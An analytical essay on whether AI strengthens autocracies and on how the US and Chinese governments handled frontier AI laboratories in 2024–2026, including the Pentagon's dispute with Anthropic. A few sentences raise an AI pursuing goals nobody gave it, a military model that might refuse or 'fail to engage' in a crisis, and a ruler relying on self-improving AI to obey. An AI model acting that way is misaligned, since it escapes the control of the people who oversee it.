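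### False alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI can't do what dictators most want from it, which is to identify opponents before they act. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold, and lowering it to catch more opponents also flags more innocent people. Because opponents are rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. In their example, a system that is right 99 per cent of the time screens a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 others.

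They conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is too strong, because it does change if the system becomes more accurate:

| Accuracy | False alarms per million people | Real threats among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | about 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 99.999% | about 10 | 1 in 2 |

Their better point is that such accuracy may be unattainable because people react to being watched. Citizens invent slang, leave their phones at home or pretend to be loyal, so last month's data become a poor guide to this month's behaviour. Local officials also distort the data, hiding incidents when Beijing wants calm and exaggerating threats when it wants vigilance.

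How much the errors matter depends on whether the government minds them, and even a 99 per cent false-alarm rate will not stop a government that is willing to lock up most of the people flagged. The worst documented case of AI-assisted repression in China is in Xinjiang, where the police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to gather data on Uyghurs and other Muslims and pick out suspects. According to internal documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called "education and training", and placed 706 in criminal detention.

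The platform did not need advanced AI either. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officers used and found that it relied largely on simple rules, such as flagging people who drove cars registered to someone else. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues question the common assumption that AI favours autocracies because they can use it without oversight or public accountability in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (2026). In Xinjiang, though, officials could detain people for such weak reasons because they faced neither.

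The Chinese government minded errors much more when they affected the whole country. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could keep someone at home. In June 2022 officials in Henan province turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. The Zhengzhou city government later admitted that this had happened to 1,317 people, and punished five officials. That November crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns, and on 7 December Beijing dropped most of its restrictions. The economy and a very infectious variant also pushed it to do so. The surveillance system was good at identifying individuals, but it had not prevented a protest by people with a shared grievance. It was more useful afterwards, when the police searched for those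 who had taken part.

Iran is a bloodier example. After the protests of 2022, it installed cameras that use AI to identify women who break its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, protesters filled the streets in all 31 provinces. Even with AI surveillance, the government needed men willing to shoot. It survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than 30,000 people may have died.

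### Loyal or competent

Those men, and the officers above them, are an old problem for dictators, because a general who can win a war can also lead a coup. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this problem mathematically in 2011, with a dictator choosing a vizier, or chief minister. A clever vizier is better at judging when a plot would succeed, and so is more likely to join one that will. Many dictators therefore promote people for loyalty and put up with bad government. Stalin purged three of his five marshals in 1937 and 1938, and in the winter of 1939 the Red Army struggled against much smaller Finland.

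*The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) explains how AI might free a dictator from having to choose between capable officials and loyal ones. The dictator could use AI to monitor capable officials closely enough to keep them honest, without relying on informers who have interests of their own. AI could also do the officials' work, leaving no capable officials to betray the ruler.

China tried monitoring its own officials with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged about 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that the trial covered only about 30 counties and cities, that most of the officials caught kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment, and that local governments had begun to switch the system off. It seems to have been good at finding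 corruption, but Beijing needed the officials it exposed in order to govern, and they had enough influence to get rid of it.

Replacing officials with AI would weaken that kind of resistance, and some governments say they want to do it. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at a Russian television channel, interrupted the evening news with an anti-war sign. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has since said with satisfaction that some of RT's presenters don't exist, so the police will never search their homes. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are ambitions, and the ministers may not have tested whether AI can do officials' jobs.

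Gunitsky and Schneier think the dictator would still depend on people, but on different ones. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge their work. The engineers could change which threats the system flags, delay a warning by a few hours, or make a camera network fail during a revolt. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guard, which helped bring down Nero by abandoning him. The Kremlin already handles such people carefully. When programmers began to leave Russia in 2022, it offered them subsidised mortgages and exemption from conscription.

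The argument is convincing about rulers but less comforting for the people they rule. Engineers who can betray a dictator make him less safe, but they may do it only for power or money. The Praetorian Guard removed several emperors, and the empire survived. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd, by contrast, can bring down a regime. A state that replaced a million officials with a thousand engineers would remove most of the people whose refusal might help its citizens, and the thousand who remained would be easier to pay and watch.

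The engineers are also a safeguard only while the systems need them. If AI becomes able to maintain and improve itself, a dictator could do without them but would then depend on the AI to obey.

Most autocracies can't build frontier models and will have to rent them. OpenAI and Oracle will run the large data centre at the heart of the Emirates' plans in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026, when Washington barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, the company switched the models off for everyone until the order ended on 30 June. A monarchy that runs half its government on American AI would be giving Washington similar power to cut off its access. Who leads in AI matters a great deal in such countries. But the leader would have to use its position to promote freedom, and selling a ruler AI that lets him govern without officials has the opposite effect.

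### Party control and censorship

Nathan Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, sees a different handicap for open societies. He argues that they can't control AI at all because power in the West is too scattered for anyone to impose a decision. Scientists and the Pope issue warnings, but legislators can't keep up, people suspect the companies of wanting a cartel, and the president calls the danger a hoax. At best, Gardels hopes the companies will pause voluntarily. In China, he argues, the Communist Party can make a decision and enforce it, and it will not tolerate a superintelligence that threatens its rule.

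His evidence is a list of threats that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen puts political security first, warning that hostile forces are using deepfakes, AI-written text and automated trolls to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. He then discusses hacking, where he names Claude Mythos, and espionage.

Gardels is right that Beijing can move faster. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required platforms to register details of recommendation systems that can sway public opinion, and a major update can trigger a security review. The United States has no comparable national register. Speed doesn't guarantee good judgement, though. Beijing imposed its pandemic controls quickly, kept them for almost three years, and then dropped them in a rush.

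He also treats control over how people use AI as the same thing as control over the AI itself. Chen is mostly worried about people who use AI against the Party or against China. The Party can make companies train a model to repeat its views, but that would not stop a far more capable system from pursuing goals nobody gave it. Ben Buchanan's suspicion that China is overconfident, which GZERO Media reported, applies here. Few Chinese laboratories publish safety evaluations, so strict rules on what a model may say have not led to much openness about what it can do.

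Other writers think the Party's need for control holds it back. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a system that spans the state and private companies and now relies on powerful AI. The political scientist Eddie Yang used Chinese censorship data to test one weakness of such systems. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), people who fear punishment write cautiously, so an AI censor has less to learn from. Its accuracy fell where there had been more censorship and repression, and fell furthest in crises, when people say what they really think. More data did not easily solve the problem.

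This "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" is probably weaker now. A modern language model's training text includes a great deal of open criticism of governments, because most of it comes from outside China. A censor built on such a model can therefore recognise a complaint even if the training text has no example of a Chinese citizen making it. It still can't detect discontent among people who write nothing, so the government may miss it too.

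Henry Farrell and two co-authors argued in an article, quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, that AI can damage autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". For example, a system trained on past arrests will send police back to the same neighbourhoods, and the new arrests will seem to prove it right. Democracies make this mistake too, but their journalists, courts and opposition parties are better placed to point it out.

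Despite censorship, Chinese laboratories are only some months behind the frontier with about a sixteenth of the compute, so censorship must hold them back much less than the shortage of chips does. Censorship and fear may harm the Chinese state's ability to govern more than they harm its models.

### What more capable AI could change

Most of this evidence concerns systems that match faces or sort people by fixed rules, and these can't follow a conversation. Language models can, and the computing power to use them on a whole population already exists. Chen says that China's AI systems process more than 140 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. If each of China's 1.4 billion people wrote 2,000 tokens a day, or roughly 1,500 words, processing all of it once would take 2.8 trillion tokens, about 2 per cent of that daily total.

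More capable AI could also reduce the number of people needed to check false alarms. At 99 per cent accuracy, one sweep of China's population would produce about 14 million false alarms. An analyst needs perhaps an hour to check each one, so one sweep would occupy 7,000 people for a year, and daily sweeps would require about 2.5 million people. A model that can read someone's records and write an assessment would take over most of that work. The model might repeat the mistakes that caused the alarm, so it would be a weaker check than an independent person. Still, it would largely remove the shortage of analysts that now limits how much a state can do with its alerts.

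Enforcement would change much more slowly. In an October 2026 *Journal of Democracy* article on authoritarian AI's "last-mile problem", Jie (Jason) Lian argues that a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey however much the state can see. In 2026 no government has machines that could replace them. Studies of facial recognition therefore can't show whether a dictator with such machines would be secure, and the strongest versions of the claim are about such a dictator.

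Mature democracies bought surveillance systems without damage to their elections, but that finding does not show that democracies would be safe with more capable AI, because it covers the years before 2022, when people still decided how to use the cameras. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that AI agents able to do most digital work could give a few companies great leverage over the state and give would-be autocrats precise surveillance, though it thinks agents might also ease some of the strain on democracies. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez that looks for authoritarian practices in democracies as well as autocracies. They pay particular attention to systems that collect data on a large scale and make decisions nobody can explain, because courts and legislators struggle to oversee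 them.

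## What governments did from 2024 to 2026

In two years the American government went from buying AI like any other customer to banning one leading laboratory from its contracts, deciding which foreigners could use the strongest models, and asking laboratories to stop a line of research. It doesn't treat ordinary software companies this way, so the prediction that high stakes would bring in the state has held up fairly well. It is less clear that officials were motivated by a contest with China for the coming century. Some of these measures came from fear of a rival, and others from a desire for investment and jobs, worry about accidents, or anger.

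### A Manhattan Project in name

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan-style programme that consisted mostly of purchasing. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would have stayed separate and private. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the companies' orders top priority with suppliers. Congress didn't set up the programme.

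The second Trump administration, which took office two months later, continued to describe AI development as a race but left most of the spending to business. On its second day, Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), which scores the forecasts in *Situational Awareness*, describes Stargate as in effect a national-security partnership presented as a commercial project. That seems to overstate the role of the government, which neither funded the project nor became its main customer.

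America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Most of its more than 90 measures help businesses build and sell things, through faster permits for data centres and power plants, fewer federal rules, and support for exporting complete packages of American chips and models. Much of this could make strategic sense if countries gain power by spreading a technology, but a government that wanted only investment and jobs would have written a similar plan.

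The decisions on chips reveal more about how much the Trump administration valued America's lead in AI. In May 2025 it scrapped the Diffusion Rule, a Biden measure that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. In November it approved the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 and HUMAIN, the Emirati and Saudi AI companies. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But the sales also reduce the American lead, and officials would probably not give up part of it for a quarter of the revenue if they believed that a lead of a few months would decide the century.

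Trump's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, came closest to the Commission's language. The executive order that launched it compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's and directed the Energy Department's national laboratories to use AI to speed up scientific research. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which built the weapon itself, Genesis left companies to build frontier models. Dubach notes that no merger of laboratories followed, nor did Congress provide trillions of dollars.

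### Two clauses in a contract

The most serious clash between the American government and an AI laboratory began over Claude's terms of use. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's versions of the model for national security work. Its terms were looser than the public ones, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

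The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) suggest that nobody objected to these limits at first. The limits were only written terms, because Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

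That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth required similar language in every Pentagon AI contract.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to March. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

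Meanwhile Michael's distrust grew. He said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. In January, an Anthropic executive raised a question with a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the record doesn't show what had worried the executive. The call requirement is the more substantial complaint, because commanders wouldn't want to phone a company in the middle of an operation, though Anthropic may have offered the arrangement as flexibility.

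On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and make Anthropic supply it without the limits.

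One threat implied that Claude was too risky to use, and the other that it was too important to lose. Rita Lin, the California judge, thought this showed that the fear of sabotage wasn't genuine. The two threats can be reconciled, because an army that depends more on a supplier has more to fear from its refusals. But that is a reason to find another supplier, and Hegseth's punishment went far beyond that.

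### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump used Truth Social to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and forbade any company doing business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

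The Treasury, the State Department and the federal personnel office obeyed at once and stopped using Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about doing business with it, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The Pentagon's agreement had been worth at most about $100 million a year, so the government's power over Anthropic came much more from its ability to frighten other customers than from its own spending.

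The official documents were narrower in scope than the posts. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, interpreted the letter to Anthropic as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. That same morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

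Michael also wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the ban. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and wrote that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. A deployed copy of Claude Gov does not change, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government abandoned the claim that the company could alter the model after deployment.

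### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

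| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252, which covers national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
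| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court interpreted "manipulate" to include training a model to refuse tasks, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions". Under this interpretation, every laboratory that trains its models to refuse anything manipulates them, and Anthropic differs from its competitors mainly because it rejected the Pentagon's clause.

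The judges also disagreed about the facts. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term. Lin found that the government wouldn't have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. She noted that the limits had been in force for two years without complaint, and that the posts by Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology. She also pointed to the concern in a government filing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, a risk that signing the clause by 5 p.m. wouldn't have removed.

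Katsas has the better argument about the Pentagon's wish to stop buying Claude, and Lin does about the ban on everyone else using it. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. They conflict most on reliability. Katsas thought officials could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" built on Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The Pentagon's tests should catch a model that routinely refuses to help with targeting, but they might miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual situation, when a commander would have no time to deal with it. That risk exists with any large language model, including the one that replaces Claude.

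Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had passed the 2018 law against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a national security threat. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also expects that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it.

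Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about "hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor (quoted in CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the designation stands, and defence contractors have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work.

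### What each side thinks a democracy requires

Hegseth argues that voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and the armed forces act within those laws. In his view, a company that adds its own rules puts the judgement of "unelected tech executives" above that of the people's representatives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product.

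In Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) affirms the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and acknowledges that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argues that in a few cases AI can undermine the democratic values it is supposed to defend, and that the law hasn't caught up with some of these cases.

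American agencies can buy records of people's movements from commercial data brokers, often without a warrant. A team of analysts might use them to follow a few hundred people. With an AI model that processes all the records, agencies could follow nearly everyone, and each step might be lawful because Congress wrote the rules when only the smaller effort was possible. Hegseth and Amodei agree that elected lawmakers should settle the matter, but they disagree about what should happen until then. Hegseth would say that Congress should change the law, and Amodei would say that his company shouldn't supply the tool until it does.

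In February, Anthropic's refusal was not a veto, because OpenAI was willing to sell and Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers. If one company were far ahead of the rest, its terms would in practice become national policy, and Hegseth's objection would be much stronger. The Pentagon's position, "all lawful uses", is only as good a safeguard as the law and the officials who interpret it, and a military AI that accepts any lawful-looking order removes people who might have questioned that order. Lin added that, whoever is right about the contract, a democratic government may not punish a company for arguing about it in public, a requirement neither side had made central to its case. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check" for such punishment.

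### Who may use the strongest models

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were seeking more access to it. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos Preview before announcing its restricted release on 7 April. On 17 April, Amodei held talks at the White House about working together. Around the same time, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using the model. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier.

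Anthropic itself decided to limit Mythos to selected partners. Within three months the government was making such decisions, first by banning foreign users in June and then, reportedly, by choosing which organisations could have the newest models. The ban was short, but it showed that Washington could temporarily shut off a commercial product without owning any of the company.

The idea that the public should own part of the AI companies has little to do with beating China. OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5 per cent public stake, which would be worth $50 billion if the company were valued at $1 trillion. The stake would give taxpayers some of the profits, and perhaps some compensation for lost jobs, but it would give the president almost no say over what the company builds.

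Policy towards China hardened again late in 2026. The 19 November licensing rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies closed a route that the administration had left open while it was approving chip sales. Unlike those sales, the rule reduces American companies' business and brings the Treasury no revenue, which makes it one of the clearest examples of a measure taken out of fear of a rival. The companies themselves have taken most of the action against distillation.

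### The pause that officials asked for

In September the treasury secretary said that America couldn't pause AI because China wouldn't. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies and the government had been holding private talks since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the government's testing centre, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Around the time of the treasury secretary's remark, the administration asked them to pause some of their AI work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

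Encryption on the internet depends on problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that someone has multiplied together. Anyone who finds a shortcut can read messages or forge identities. This includes old messages, because adversaries store encrypted traffic now in the hope of reading it later. The NSA warned of this on 2 December, when it urged a faster move to new standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). The new "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics, which the discoveries don't affect.

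On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and withheld their methods. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* adds that both companies had restricted access to the findings even among their own staff and would finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

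Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) dates the request to some weeks earlier. The companies' joint statement responded indirectly: "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries" (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). The companies were using Bessent's argument about China against a request from his own government.

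VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. If China would most likely get these discoveries by stealing them, a pause keeps them out of its reach. If Chinese laboratories would make the discoveries themselves, a pause helps only until they catch up, perhaps seven months. That time would still be useful if everyone else could change their encryption as fast as two AI companies can, but banks, hospitals and power grids probably can't.

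VandeHei also reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. His report rests on one journalist's private conversations. If it is right, officials have gained the power to block models without Congress granting it, and the companies have gone along with it. The companies may agree with the officials about the danger, and they may also fear being treated as Anthropic was in February.

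### China steers and buys

China's main AI policy in these years promoted adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for an "AI+" campaign to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The council wants more than 70 per cent use of new kinds of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The guidelines don't say exactly what counts as use, so officials will find it easy to declare the targets met. None of the targets is to have the world's best model, which fits the view that Beijing is competing more to spread AI than to reach superintelligence.

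The Chinese government guides the country's AI laboratories but does not run them. A national AI investment fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, far less than the big American companies are spending. The Wall Street Journal reported that in early 2025 the authorities advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to restrict American researchers' freedom in a similar way, but only after a government project had begun.

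Beijing's chip policy is the clearest sign that it fears the United States. In July 2025 regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in a chip it makes for China, and they later discouraged companies from buying its products. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese chips. Growth alone doesn't explain these measures, because they further restrict laboratories already short of compute. They protect China from an American embargo and Chinese chipmakers from competition.

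China's military buys AI from many suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes won much of the work, but so did many younger companies that reported no state ownership. Reuters found a dozen military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models. In February 2025, the state arms maker Norinco showed a vehicle that used DeepSeek to carry out combat support autonomously.

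The Chinese army doesn't need to negotiate terms of use with DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its models under a licence that allows almost anything. A laboratory that releases a model this way can't stop any army, Chinese or foreign, from using it. Hegseth would also get "all lawful uses" from an open model, but that model would be some months behind the best.

### What the allies did

Most allied governments worried more about depending on America than about losing to China. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. That August South Korea chose five teams to develop national models. Its public funding was small by American standards, and the aim was to have a fallback.

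Britain tied itself more closely to Washington. It joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days later. The United States renamed its own institute in June. Even so, in September 2026 the White House put American testers ahead of the British institute. But in December Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the cryptographic discovery was new and valid, as quoted in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. He could hardly have said so unless someone had shared at least part of it with Britain.

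### Sorting the motives

Fear of China best explains the November chip rule and the request to pause cryptographic research. Beijing's fear of America explains its turn against Nvidia. Commercial motives explain most of the Action Plan, the sales to China and the Gulf, and the interest in public stakes. The voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 is mainly a safety measure, although testing for hacking ability also serves security.

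The ban on Anthropic fits none of these. It took away a tool that Hegseth himself considered exquisite, so it can't have been meant to strengthen America against its rivals in the short run. He presented it as a defence of civilian control over the military, while Lin described it as a reprisal against a critic. This complicates the prediction that governments will step in when the stakes are high. Officials who believe AI will decide the course of the century may want control of it, but that belief doesn't stop them from using that control in ordinary political quarrels.

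### Scoring the forecasts

Aschenbrenner gave his forecasts dates in June 2024, and some of them still have two years to run.

| Forecast in Situational Awareness | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that hacks critical systems by itself | Happened, with Mythos Preview in April and the attack on Hugging Face in July |
| Around 2026 or 2027, Washington turns sombre and asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | Partly. A commission asked in 2024 and the NSA took fright in 2026, but Trump called the warnings a hoax |
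| The leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge | No. They remain competitors |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | No. Private companies are paying |
| Democracies form a coalition | Mostly the reverse. Washington restricted its allies' access |
| Between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site | No. The nearest thing is the small cryptography team that the NSA asked for |
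| A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not yet, with the deadline still open |

Aschenbrenner predicted the technology and the alarm it would cause well, but so far he has predicted the response of governments badly. Dubach, using evidence up to May 2026, also found his forecasts about computing and energy much better than those about politics. Since then, the cryptography episode has brought events slightly closer to his forecasts about governments. For the first time, the intelligence agencies asked the laboratories to put a line of research under something like wartime rules, and they did so after results convinced them, as he had predicted.

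The rival forecast, soft nationalization, has been more accurate. Its proponents expected the companies to stay separate and private while officials gained a growing say over testing, customers, foreign access and dangerous research, and each of those things happened in 2026. This forecast was also much easier to get right, and it was less accurate about how government control would grow. Its proponents expected a step-by-step increase, but Washington loosened its chip controls before tightening them, banned foreigners from two models for only a few weeks, and expelled Anthropic from the Pentagon while the NSA was starting to use the company's best model.

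Neither Aschenbrenner nor jhallard, the former laboratory engineer, anticipated that the government's harshest act against a laboratory would be to drive it away. Aschenbrenner imagined the state absorbing the laboratories, and jhallard imagined it pressing one until it fell behind. Anthropic hasn't fallen behind, as its models are still at the top of the rankings in December. But Lin's injunction blocked much of the ban within a month, and the government never forced the company to retrain Claude, which is how the decline begins in jhallard's account.

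Soft nationalization is therefore the better description of 2026, but it may not describe 2028 well. A merger of the laboratories, a large appropriation by Congress, or an order moving researchers to a guarded site would strongly support Aschenbrenner's view. If the companies merely continue to seek the NSA's permission, the government will have much of the control he thought it needed, but without the project he expected it to require.
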